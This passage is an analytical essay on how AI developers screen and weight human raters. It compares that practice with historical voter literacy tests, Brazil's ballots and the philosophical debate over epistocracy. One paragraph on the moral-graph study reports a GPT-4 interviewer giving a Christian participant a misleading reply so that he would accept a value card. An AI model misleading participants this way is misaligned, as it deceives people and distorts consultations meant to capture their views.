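Most of the human judgements that go into a chatbot come from paid raters. Developers have been selecting those raters for years, but it was never easy to say what made a good one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper from 2019, acknowledges that many of its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, and that low agreement made it harder to check the quality of the raters' work.

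OpenAI used a more elaborate test for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked chatbot responses and wrote their own answers to delicate prompts. They also said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, but they treated these cut-offs loosely and made the final choice subjectively.

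OpenAI wanted people who would notice harmful content, including content that offends groups they don't belong to, and a test is a reasonable way to find them. But the ranking test rewarded candidates for sharing the researchers' taste. If the researchers liked gentle answers, a candidate who preferred blunt ones would score lower even if she had read them carefully. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes developers using the same standard to pick "super raters", the well-performing group whose labels agree closely with the researchers'.

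OpenAI also hired some raters who did not take the screening test, and kept their answers out of training. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters, so screening evidently didn't make people more consistent, though that was not its main purpose. Both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. OpenAI also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of its raters. These models predicted the remaining raters' choices 69.6% of the time, only slightly below the 72.4% for the raters they were trained on.

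So it may not matter much which raters a developer picks for everyday requests. But the results are weak evidence about questions of value, because only 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model were requests for a moral judgement. Most were requests for things like a piece of writing or a list of ideas.

By 2025 developers were paying for professional knowledge. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title means "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them". The feature explains that a computer can run code to see whether it works, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement,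 so developers pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

One worker in the feature, whom it calls Katya, was a journalist who moved into marketing and then lost her work to AI. An AI system interviewed her, and Mercor hired her to write sample questions, ideal answers and the criteria that made them ideal. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what for. Her next job was to grade a chatbot's conversations with users, partly on whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users appeared to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

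Katya's experience qualified her to judge marketing copy, but less clearly to decide what tone suits a learner in Vietnam. The same problem arises when a lawyer writes criteria for a chatbot's answers. She knows whether the chatbot has described a tenant's rights correctly, but her criteria may also have to cover how bluntly it should tell the tenant that he will probably lose. The tenant's view on that might be worth as much as hers.

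### When a question has a right answer

Probability gives a precise reason to give some people more weight on the factual part of such a task. Suppose five people each say whether a chatbot's statement about tenancy law is true. Assume that the statement is equally likely to be true or false at the start, and that the five people make mistakes independently. When someone who is right with probability *p* calls the statement true, the odds that it is true are multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). That factor is 9 for a person who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time.

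Because the errors are independent, we can multiply everyone's factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the best weight for each vote:

weight = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Say two of the five are right 90% of the time and the other three 60%. With natural logarithms, each strong member has a weight of 2.20 and each weak member 0.41. The three weak members together have a weight of 1.22, so they can't outvote even one strong member. They affect the result only when the two strong members disagree, and then the majority of the three decides.

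| The two strong members | How often this happens | Equal votes are right | Weighted votes are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 93.6% | 100% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 87.7% | 92.7% |

With equal votes, the group is slightly less accurate than either strong member alone (90%). With weighted votes it is more accurate, because the weak members help break ties. Screening them out would bring accuracy back down to 90%. A developer that knows how accurate people are should therefore usually let everyone answer and weight their votes, instead of admitting only the best. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of log 1, which is zero, so their vote doesn't affect the result.

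If the two strong members learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the weighted vote is right only 90% of the time. If their credentials mean nothing and all five members are right 60% of the time, the weighted vote is right 67.1% of the time and the equal vote 68.3%. In this example, at least, a mistaken weighting lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, while a correct one raises it by five.

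Supporters of epistocracy, which would give more political power to people judged more knowledgeable, can appeal to similar reasoning. It works poorly for questions of value, because there are no correct answers to score people against and so no *p* to put into the formula. In the earlier example of whether a chatbot should alert parents when a 16-year-old mentions self-harm, weighting answers by accuracy could help settle whether alerts make teenagers safer, but not how much Carla ought to care about a teenager's privacy.

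### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Even for factual questions, developers often have no answer key. Dawid and Skene published a way around this in 1979, and *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites it as early work on correcting for raters' errors. Their algorithm estimates the right answers and people's accuracy together:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a provisional right answer.
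2. Score each person against those answers to estimate how often they are right.
3. Work out the answers again, counting accurate people's votes for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

(The full version estimates a separate error rate for each possible right answer, so it can learn that someone raises many false alarms but rarely misses a real problem.)

Agreement is a good sign of accuracy when everyone is looking for the same thing, such as a fracture on an X-ray. People who can see the fracture tend to agree with one another, whereas careless people make different mistakes.

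It is a bad sign when people want different things. Suppose ten raters judge whether each of 100 chatbot responses is acceptable. Twenty-five of the responses give frank information about illegal drugs, which seven raters think is fine and three think is wrong. The three are careful and never tick the wrong box by accident, so they differ from the majority on exactly those 25 responses. The seven are a bit careless, and each ticks the wrong box on five of the 100.

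A simple version of the algorithm, with one accuracy figure per person, would rate the careless seven at about 95% and the careful three at 75%. Under the formula above, their weights would be 2.94 and 1.10. Each dissenter would then count for less than 40% as much as a member of the majority on every response, including the 75 that have nothing to do with drugs. The algorithm would be treating an unusual moral view as incompetence. The dissenters would also be on the borderline of OpenAI's 75% cut-off for InstructGPT if the researchers sided with the majority.

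A developer can reduce this problem by repeating questions and checking whether each person's answers stay the same. *Dealing with Disagreements* mentions work by Gordon and colleagues, who used the consistency of individual raters to separate stable opinions from noise. The three dissenters would do very well on this test. But the kidney studies found that even thoughtful people waver when a choice is close, so it would be safer to score consistency only on easy questions.

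### What raters disagree about

Researchers who study data labelling used to treat most disagreement as error, and many have changed their minds. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of how models detect sexism in Arabic dialects, reviews the reasons. One is an experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. The disagreements persisted as more ratings were collected, whereas the ratings should have settled on a single answer if the disagreements had been random slips.

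Agreement is often low when the subject is emotion or offence. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports Cohen's kappa for two well-known datasets: 0.27 for one of emotions and 0.46 for one of hate speech. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. If two raters each label half of all comments as hateful, they would agree on 50% of comments by chance, and a kappa of 0.46 means that they agree on 73%.

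Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than their values. The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, went back over their disagreements and explained them. They had at first chosen exactly the same answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Sometimes a rater had made a mistake, and sometimes two raters had picked different answers but accepted that both were correct. With these cases set aside, agreement rose to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because raters had interpreted the comment differently.

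This suggests that a developer should ask people why they disagree before it decides how much each of them should count. It can then correct slips and keep both answers when they are compatible. For the remaining disagreements, *Dealing with Disagreements* proposes training a model to predict each rater's answers separately, which preserves the differences until somebody decides how to handle them. The paper notes that differences over hate speech and emotion can come from the raters' own value systems. A majority vote may then override the people a comment was aimed at.

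### Letting people judge values instead of one another

Another approach is to compare values instead of rating people. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that the usual ways of including expertise all require somebody to pick the experts in advance, and so miss expertise that nobody thought to look for. Examples are weighting by credentials and using briefings prepared by chosen experts. In their method, participants say which of two values is wiser for a particular situation, and a value judged wiser gains influence regardless of who proposed it. They call the result a *moral graph*.

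Five hundred Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation, tried the process. Each picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do, one from a parent whose 10-year-old won't do his homework, and one from a user who wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The process took about 15 minutes.

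First, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should respond. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to. The aim was to find considerations that matter in themselves. For example, when you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, it has to be open, but you care about whether you can talk there. The chatbot summarised the answers on a card with a title and a short list of things to attend to. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and merging duplicates left 85 distinct values.

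Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who move from one value to another. In one story, the person stops listing diverse viewpoints and starts helping others articulate their own. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew a link from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 100 links.

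Finally, Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if many links lead to it, and higher still if those links come from values that also score well. Suppose some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A. Then D gets some credit from the comparison of A with B, although nobody compared D with B. They liken this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, instead of holding a vote among all the candidates.

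About 89% of participants felt well represented, and when the researchers showed people where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. In surveys afterwards, the method did better on every relevant question than two 300-person exercises on Polis, one of which repeated the public constitution's procedure.

The evidence that the graph finds expertise is weaker. On the abortion question, Klingefjord and colleagues treated women who had considered having an abortion as people with relevant experience. A language model found 60 interviews in which the participant mentioned this. The most common value among these women was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgements came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is the pattern one would hope for, but it is one value on one question. The value also came up in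 only 22% of the 60 interviews, or about 13, and the other women expressed 19 different values. So the graph promoted the most common view in a divided group, and we don't know whether that view was the wisest.

The stories are the method's weakest point. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with persuasive writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to show half the participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. If most of that half also approved, the links would be poor evidence of which values people consider wiser.

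The chatbot that interviews participants can also distort their views. One participant, a Christian, began by calling abortion murder. The chatbot eventually offered a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would encourage people of other faiths to follow a false god. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and the participant accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot's reply was misleading. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report from the group behind the method, the project's goal was a single model that people of every ideology and culture could consider wise.

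The design has other limits. The sample was entirely American. People judged what a wise human would do, which may differ from what a chatbot should do in the same conversation. About 4% of the time, the researchers could find no value that both sides thought wiser, and in those cases the graph gives no recommendation.

The 2024 study did not go as far as training a model. The Meaning Alignment Institute released one, *WiseLLama-8B*, later that year. According to its description, the training conversations were synthetic: a series of prompts had a language model work out which considerations mattered in each situation and write a response to match. The description does not mention any votes by participants. Edelman and colleagues still present the moral graph as a promising example of how to represent values, though they describe work of this kind as "still mostly theoretical".

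## Competence tests for voters and what they did

Governments screened and weighted voters long before AI developers did the same to survey respondents. Many US states and Brazil required people to show that they could read before voting, and Britain gave university graduates a second vote until 1948. A *competence requirement* is a test or condition of knowledge or ability that a person must meet before their view counts. Officials notoriously used the American tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Tests that were run fairly also did harm, and a well-meaning developer is most likely to repeat the harm done by fair tests.

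### Mississippi's constitution of 1890

In 1890 Mississippi elected 134 delegates to write a new state constitution. Nearly 58% of the population was Black, but all but one of the delegates were white, and the delegates said openly that they had come to restrict Black voting. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbade them to restrict voting explicitly by race. *Voting in Mississippi* (1965), the report of an investigation by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, explains how they did it with rules that never mentioned race.

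Voters would have to pay a $2 poll tax and live in the state for two years. They would lose the vote for burglary or theft but not for murder or rape, because the delegates associated theft with Black people. Section 244 added a test in which an applicant had to read a section of the state constitution, understand it when someone read it aloud, or give a reasonable interpretation of it. One delegate put illiteracy at 10% or more among white Mississippians and 60% among Black Mississippians. Supporters intended the alternatives to reading as a loophole for white men who could not read. The registrar chose the section and judged the answer, and the law gave him no standard for either.

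| Share of voting-age population on the rolls (men only before 1900) | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 66.9% | 55.0% |
| 1892 | 5.7% | 56.5% |
| 1899 | 9.1% | 81.5% |
| 1955 | 4.3% | 59.6% |

The test was only one cause of this. White Mississippians had used violence and fraud against Black voters since 1875, and in the early 1900s the Democratic Party began to let only white people vote in its primaries, which decided nearly every election in the state. The test mattered more after the Supreme Court ended the white primary in 1944. In 1954 Mississippi's voters made it harder by requiring applicants to read and interpret a section of the state constitution and to explain the duties of citizenship. The new rules exempted anyone already registered, which meant about two-thirds of white adults and one in twenty Black adults.

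### How registrars passed and failed people

By the 1960s applicants took the test by filling in a form at the county courthouse. After giving their name, job and address, they copied out a section that the registrar had picked, wrote an interpretation of it and described a citizen's duties. The law required applicants to complete the form without errors or help. From 1962 local newspapers had to print each applicant's name, which exposed Black applicants to reprisals. Registrars could no longer tell most applicants why they had failed, because the legislature counted an explanation as help.

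The Commission's lawyers reviewed the forms from Issaquena County, where in October 1964 every white adult was registered to vote and no Black adult was. Over about three and a half years, white applicants had completed about 150 forms, and every white applicant had passed on the first attempt. Ninety Black applicants had completed 128 forms. Nine of them passed, most needing several tries and passing only after federal investigators had arrived.

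Before Black residents began applying, the registrar gave 107 of 133 white applicants one of three easy sections, such as "All elections by the people shall be by ballot". Nearly half the Black applicants got very difficult ones. Section 182, for instance, sets out in a single sentence of more than 100 words when the legislature may exempt new factories from tax. The marking was also unfair. One white applicant passed after interpreting a section about state senators as "equible wrights". Fifteen others gave identical answers to that section, so somebody had evidently helped them. By contrast, a registrar rejected a Black applicant for "Error in spilling", according to vLex's reference article *Literacy Test*.

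Registrars in two other counties of the region did not choose which section each applicant got. In Humphreys County, G. H. Hood worked through the constitution's 286 sections in order, so any applicant could get a hard one. When a commissioner asked Hood to interpret section 182, he began reading it aloud, conferred with his lawyer and declined to answer. He had never had to take the test. Sixteen Black residents had taken it in the six months before the hearing, and all had failed.

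In Washington County, applicants drew one of several fairly easy sections from a box, and Black witnesses thought the marking was fair. About 12% of Black adults there had registered, which was high for Mississippi but low for the South, so a fair registrar evidently removed only part of the obstacle. The typical Black adult in the county had left school after fifth grade, while the typical white adult had completed twelfth. Schooling can't explain the whole shortfall, because the poll tax and the fear of losing a job probably kept people away too.

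### Grandfather clauses and the courts

Louisiana protected its white voters more directly. Its 1898 constitution made registering much harder but exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote before 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Black people in Louisiana first got the vote in 1868, so this *grandfather clause* exempted almost no one who was not white. The state had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 5,320 in 1900, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Political Participation* (1968). The Supreme Court struck down a similar Oklahoma clause in 1915, and in 1921 Louisiana adopted an interpretation test instead.

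For decades the courts rejected some unfair tests but allowed testing itself. In *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959), a Black woman in North Carolina had refused to take a test that required her to read and write any section of the state constitution. Justice Douglas wrote for a unanimous court that a state may apply a literacy test to all voters regardless of race. He warned that a test that looks fair can still be used to discriminate, but nobody had made that charge in this case. Nineteen states had a literacy requirement at the time. Most asked only for reading or writing, but Georgia also let people qualify by showing good character and correctly answering 20 of 30 questions, one of which asked for the name of the local judge.

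In *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a poll tax but left in place its earlier ruling allowing literacy tests. The justices reasoned that literacy, unlike payment of a tax, has some connection with using a vote intelligently.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's test in *Louisiana v. United States* (1965). It found that registrars could pick any passage from the state or federal constitution, decide whether to test people orally or in writing, and accept whatever interpretation they liked. Registrars had failed Black applicants far better educated than themselves. "This is not a test, but a trap", the justices concluded. In the 21 parishes (Louisiana's counties) where registrars had used the test, Black registration had fallen from 25,361 to 10,351 while white registration grew.

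By then Louisiana had a more objective test ready. It required applicants to draw one of ten cards and answer at least four of its six multiple-choice questions correctly. The court did not decide whether this test was lawful, but barred its use in those 21 parishes until everyone there registered again. Otherwise, white voters who had registered easily would have stayed on the rolls, while Black citizens whom registrars had kept out would have had to pass the new test.

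### Why Congress suspended fair tests as well

The Voting Rights Act of August 1965 suspended every "test or device" in states and counties that had used one in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted. The term covered requirements to read or interpret text, reach a certain level of education, know a particular subject, prove good moral character, or have existing voters vouch for the applicant. Six southern states and 40 counties in North Carolina met the conditions. Congress extended the ban to the whole country in 1970.

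The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights estimated that Black registration in Mississippi rose from 6.7% of the voting-age population in November 1964 to 59.8% in September 1967. The later figure is rough, because the race of 176,099 registered voters was unknown and the Commission assumed that three-quarters of those who had signed up since the Act were Black. Without that adjustment it is 41.1%, still six times the earlier rate. Suspending the test was one cause of the increase, but federal examiners also went into the most resistant counties, and civil rights groups ran registration drives. Black registration also rose in Florida, where the Act did not suspend any tests, but only from 51.2% to 63.6%.

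Congress could have ordered registrars to run the tests fairly instead. Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach advised senators against this. He argued that states had given Black children inferior schools for decades, so a uniform test would make their poor schooling an excuse for denying them the vote.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), Gaston County, North Carolina, wanted its literacy test back and argued that it had re-registered its voters impartially in 1962. The justices accepted that it had. Registrars only asked people to copy one of three sentences from the state constitution, which is about as easy as a literacy test can be. But in 1919, 98% of the county's white teachers had qualified for a regular teaching certificate, compared with 5% of its Black teachers. Between 1908 and 1929, when nearly half of the county's voters had been of school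 age, Black teachers' pay ranged from about a fifth to a half of white teachers' pay.

The justices ruled against the county, holding that impartial testing "would serve only to perpetuate these inequities in a different form". Better schools would prepare young Black people to pass but would not help their parents. The ruling was narrow because the county had provided the bad schools itself. The justices left open whether a government could use a test if it was not responsible for the gap in education.

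### What people lost along with the vote

Losing the vote is an insult, but it need not make people poorer if the remaining voters look after their interests. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, tested whether voters did so by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These counties had similar economies and customs, but their states restricted voting at different times and in different ways. Poll taxes and literacy tests each lowered turnout by 8% to 22%. Disenfranchisement reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10% to 23% and had no significant effect in white schools. A county that started with 50 Black children per teacher would have ended up with 56 to 65.

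Landowners gained, as farmland rose in value by 3.5% even though the Black population, which supplied much of the labour, fell by 4%. Naidu uses a model of the farm economy to estimate that Black workers collectively lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained 12%, while poor white people benefited little. Those income figures depend on the model's assumptions. The loss of teachers is more direct evidence. It also helped to sustain the tests, since children with fewer teachers would find it harder to pass them as adults.

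The process reversed after 1965. Cascio and Washington's *Valuing the Vote* (2012) examined the money that southern states passed on to their counties. The published version (2014) follows counties over 20 years and combines three comparisons: before and after the Voting Rights Act, between counties with more and fewer Black residents, and between states that had used literacy tests and those that had not. This design would largely cancel out the effect of a federal programme that helped every county with many Black residents, because the programme would affect both groups of states.

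Where literacy tests ended, turnout and state funding both rose more in counties with more Black residents. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports an extra 0.57% in state funding per person for each percentage point of Black population. A county that was 40% Black would therefore have gained about 11% relative to one that was 20% Black. Cascio and Washington estimate that funding rose roughly in proportion to turnout. Wright (2020) argues in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South* that white southerners also gained economically overall from the Voting Rights Act.

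These studies show that governments neglected people who could not vote. But the white South had chosen its electorate by race, so the studies do not show that an electorate chosen in good faith for its knowledge would lead to the same neglect.

### Brazil's written ballots

From the 1880s until 1985, Brazil barred people who could not read from voting. In 1980 they still made up about a quarter of adults. After the ban ended, the ballot paper was still a kind of reading test, because people voting for legislators had to write down a candidate's name or number. Many left the paper blank or made a mistake that spoiled their vote.

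In 1996 Brazil began using voting machines with a numeric keypad and a screen that showed the candidate's photograph, first in local elections in the largest cities. In the 1998 state and national elections, it generally used them only in municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Thomas Fujiwara's *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015) compared municipalities just above and just below that line, which should otherwise have been similar. The machines turned spoiled and blank ballots equal to more than 10% of turnout into valid votes, mainly among less educated people.

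Fujiwara then compared states, because those with more voters in large municipalities got more of the machines early. As the machines spread, health care's share of state budgets rose by about 3.4 percentage points. This mattered most to poorer Brazilians, who rely on public clinics. Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, with no similar change among more educated mothers. The comparison between states is weaker evidence than the one around the 40,500 line, since states differ in many ways, but the pattern among mothers fits the explanation well.

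Brazil's officials do not seem to have kept the paper ballot to silence the poor, and they did not choose which voters could cope with it. Those who filled it in correctly were better educated on average, but under their influence the states still spent less on something that poorer people badly needed. This also counts against the view that less knowledgeable voters make policy worse, since in this case their votes seem to have made babies healthier.

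### Extra votes for the educated

A gentler alternative is to let everybody vote but give some people more votes. Graduates of British universities could once vote for a university member of parliament as well as for one where they lived. In 1945 the universities had 12 of the 640 seats in the House of Commons, probably too few to have much effect on policy overall. Some of the seats went to reformers with few ties to the main parties, such as Eleanor Rathbone, who campaigned for family allowances, and A. P. Herbert, who steered a divorce reform through parliament. The Labour government abolished the university seats in 1948 on the principle that each person should have one vote.

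In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), John Stuart Mill suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three for a foreman and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. He developed the argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought everyone should have a say because people without one are easily overlooked. But he also thought that a vote is power over other people, and that nobody has a right to as much of that power as someone with better judgement.

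Mill's proposal for extra votes had limits that his critics sometimes forget. He argued that the educated must never have enough extra votes to outvote everyone else and pass laws that favor their own class. Wealth alone should not entitle anyone to extra votes, and even the poorest person should be able to earn them by passing an examination. He proposed using occupation to allocate extra votes only until there was a proper system of national examinations.

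Mill also wanted to exclude people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic. Would-be voters would have to copy a sentence from an English book in front of the registrar and work out a sum, a slightly harder test than Gaston County's. He believed that society had to offer everyone an education first, but that if it failed to, those left out should bear the hardship. The Supreme Court took the opposite view in 1969, and it is hard to see why people the state had wronged should lose the vote because of it.

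### Brennan's case for a competent electorate

The philosopher Jason Brennan gives the best-known modern argument for epistocracy in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) and his book *Against Democracy* (2016). He begins with a murder trial in which the jurors ignore the evidence, or convict because they dislike the defendant's religion. Enforcing their verdict would be wrong, since the defendant is entitled to a competent decision when so much is at stake and he cannot refuse to comply. Elections also lead to decisions that governments impose by force, on matters such as war, prison and taxes. Brennan argues that citizens therefore have a similar right, and that an ignorant or irrational electorate violates it.

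He does not expect voters to fix this themselves. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people have little reason to study the issues carefully, and many enjoy politics the way that sports fans enjoy backing a team. Brennan considers several remedies, including an examination for voters and extra votes for those who pass one. He thinks a government should try them on a small scale first and adopt them only if they work better than democracy. (Another of his proposals does without excluding anyone, by estimating how the public would vote if it were informed.)

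One weakness of the argument is that it concerns the competence of the decision, not of each person who takes part in it. Random errors can cancel out in a large group, so an electorate may decide competently even if most of its members know little. Brennan answers that voters' errors lean in the same direction, and the surveys about invented laws suggest that this can happen. The jury example also supports a milder remedy than the one he draws from it. Courts pick jurors largely at random, remove those with an obvious bias and spend days teaching them about the case, rather than giving them an examination in forensic science.

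### Estlund's objections and Brennan's replies

David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) and *Democratic Authority* (2008) he denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know what someone should eat, but she has no right to force him to eat it. On Estlund's view, power over others needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept. He thinks no particular group's claim to wisdom would meet that condition, because reasonable people disagree about what political wisdom involves and who has it.

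Brennan replies that democracies already apply a standard that some reasonable people reject. Democracies deny the vote to all 15-year-olds because too few are considered ready for it, even though some know more than most adults. He also suggests letting the public choose the definition of competence by an ordinary democratic vote. He argues that people may be able to describe a good voter without being good voters themselves.

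The comparison with age is partly fair, but everyone who is 15 will be 18 in three years, whereas a person who fails an examination at 50 may never pass. Mississippi let the public choose in 1954, and a majority approved a harsher test in a referendum, but nearly all the voters were white and exempt from it. A fair vote on a competence test would have to include the people it might exclude, and those who failed would have to be included in the next vote on whether to keep it.

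Estlund's other objection is that even if education makes people better voters, the educated might also be richer or whiter than everyone else and share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. Some may be biases that nobody has identified yet, so we can't simply correct for them.

Brennan concedes that a political knowledge test in the United States today would favour white people, men and those with higher incomes. But he points to research suggesting that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, not for themselves. If so, well-informed voters might serve a poor family better than that family's own ignorant votes would. He adds that racist officials ran the southern literacy tests in bad faith, which is not a reason to reject a test run honestly. If unequal schools leave some groups less informed, he would rather improve the schools than let uninformed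 people make decisions for everyone.

The Brazilian results are hard to reconcile with the first of these replies. Voters who could fill in the paper ballot may have sincerely wanted what was best for Brazil, but the states spent more on clinics only once other people's votes began to count. Well-meaning people may not know what it is like to depend on a clinic. Gaston County is a problem for Brennan's remedy, since better schools would take a generation to produce better-informed voters, and the parents would have no vote in the meantime.

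A developer or government could try to correct the imbalance by weighting, so that each race, sex and income group counted for its share of the population. Sean Ingham and David Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), argue that Estlund's worry extends beyond such groups. Suppose that 20% of both men and women care for a disabled relative and have little time to follow the news. Half of everyone else passes a political knowledge test, but only 10% of the carers do. Out of 500 men, 200 non-carers and 10 carers pass, and the same happens among 500 women. Carers make up 20% of the public but under 5% of those who passed. Weighting by sex doesn't change that figure, and nobody will think to weight by caring unless they already suspect it matters.

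Other critics cite evidence that people who know more about politics are also more partisan and better at explaining away facts they dislike. In *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (2022), Adam Gibbons argues that this evidence doesn't yet show that an epistocracy would perform worse than a democracy. That seems right, but the case for epistocracy is also unproven. No country has run an honest, modern epistocracy, so both sides extrapolate from studies of individual voters and from a historical record in which most of the tests were dishonest.

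### A lottery followed by lessons

Claudio López-Guerra's proposal avoids most of these problems by selecting voters first and informing them afterwards. In *The Enfranchisement Lottery* (2011), he imagines a country that draws a random sample of citizens before each election. Only they may vote, and they first meet in small groups to learn about the choices on the ballot. Nobody has to pass a test to be included. The sample resembles the public in every respect, including ones that nobody has measured, so carers would make up about 20% of it. Everyone has the same chance of selection, and people who aren't selected have no reason to feel that the state considers them stupid.

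This is close to a deliberative poll with a binding result, and it has some of the same problems. Whoever writes the lessons has great influence, and a few thousand voters are much easier to bribe or threaten than a few million. Chance also matters more. If 51% of a fully taught public would support a proposal, a random sample of 1,000 would fail to produce a majority for it about a quarter of the time. A sample of 10,000 would fail only about 2% of the time but would cost far more to teach. People who were not drawn would also have to live under a decision they had no part in. This is a stronger form of Lafont's objection, because the sample's decision is binding.

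These drawbacks are mostly smaller for value elicitation. A developer can't interview everyone, so it has to sample the public anyway, and it can treat a close result as a sign of disagreement instead of declaring a winner. Selecting people at random and then teaching them therefore has a clear advantage over screening them for knowledge, wherever the developer can afford the teaching.

### What a consultation on AI shares with these tests

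A developer that screens survey respondents takes away no one's rights, because no one has a right to be surveyed. The results are usually only advice, and someone who fails one company's screen can still take another's survey, whereas many Black citizens in Mississippi never voted in their lives. But a developer that uses the same screen every year will keep turning away the same kinds of people, and their exclusion can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

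The registrar's discretion is the easiest feature to remove. Anthropic's 2023 screen had fixed questions and fixed qualifying answers, so nobody could admit an applicant as a favour. A company that picks its paid raters partly by subjective judgement has discretion more like the registrar's, as do staff who decide afterwards which of the public's proposals to accept. Keeping records also helps. Federal lawyers could prove what happened in Issaquena County because the old forms were still in the files, although Mississippi had authorised registrars to destroy such records in 1960. A developer could keep the answers of people who fail its screen and let outsiders compare them with the answers of those who pass.

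Fixed questions do not correct for unequal schooling. People who read about AI and discuss it with friends probably have more education and free time than people who don't. Developers did not run the schools, so the reasoning about responsibility in the Gaston County case does not apply to them, but Brazil's ballot paper caused harm that nobody had planned. A knowledge screen could easily exclude someone who struggles with official letters, even though she might have the most to gain from a chatbot that explains them plainly and the most to lose from one that gets them wrong. Gaston County's registrars could not make up for years of bad schooling at the counter, but a developer may need only an hour to explain what a chatbot does with a person's data.

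Consultations on AI closely resemble the old tests in one way, because the examiner has an interest in the result. Mississippi's registrars were elected county clerks, so they answered to the voters already on the rolls. A developer decides what counts as knowledge, marks the answers and sells the product under discussion. Even well-meaning staff may judge people to be well informed because those people think about the product as they do. One way to check is to ask everyone the policy questions before applying the knowledge test. If those who pass are much keener on the company's plans than those who fail, and a short lesson for those who fail does not close the gap, the test is probably selecting people for their outlook as well as their knowledge.

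## Estimating what people would say if they knew more

A developer that has surveyed people can also estimate their informed opinion without teaching or excluding anyone. Political scientists have done this since the 1990s to estimate how the public would vote if everyone knew as much as its best-informed members. They need each person's opinion, demographic details, and a measure of knowledge, usually a short quiz.

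The method compares people who are alike except in what they know. If well-informed nurses in their forties answer differently from poorly informed ones, the researcher treats the difference as the effect of knowledge. The researcher then predicts what each poorly informed nurse would say if she or he had a perfect score on a knowledge test.

### The equation and a worked example

A common version of the model is a logistic regression:

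log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bK* + *cD* + *d*(*K* × *D*)

Here *p* is the probability that a person supports a policy, *K* is their quiz score from 0 to 1, and *D* is a characteristic such as sex, coded 0 or 1. Real models include many characteristics. The last term, an interaction, allows the effect of knowledge to vary with *D*. After fitting the model to the survey, the researcher sets *K* to 1 for everyone, leaves *D* unchanged, calculates each person's new *p* and averages the results.

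Suppose the public consists of two groups of 100 people.

| | Informed members | Support among them | Other members | Support among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 60% | 20 | 40% |
| Group B | 20 | 40% | 80 | 30% |

In group A, 48 informed members and 8 others support the policy. In group B, 8 informed members and 24 others do. Raw support is therefore 88 out of 200, or 44%. If a developer counts only the 100 informed people, support appears to be 56%. The model instead predicts that if everyone were informed, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would support the policy. Since the groups are the same size, estimated support among a fully informed public is 50%.

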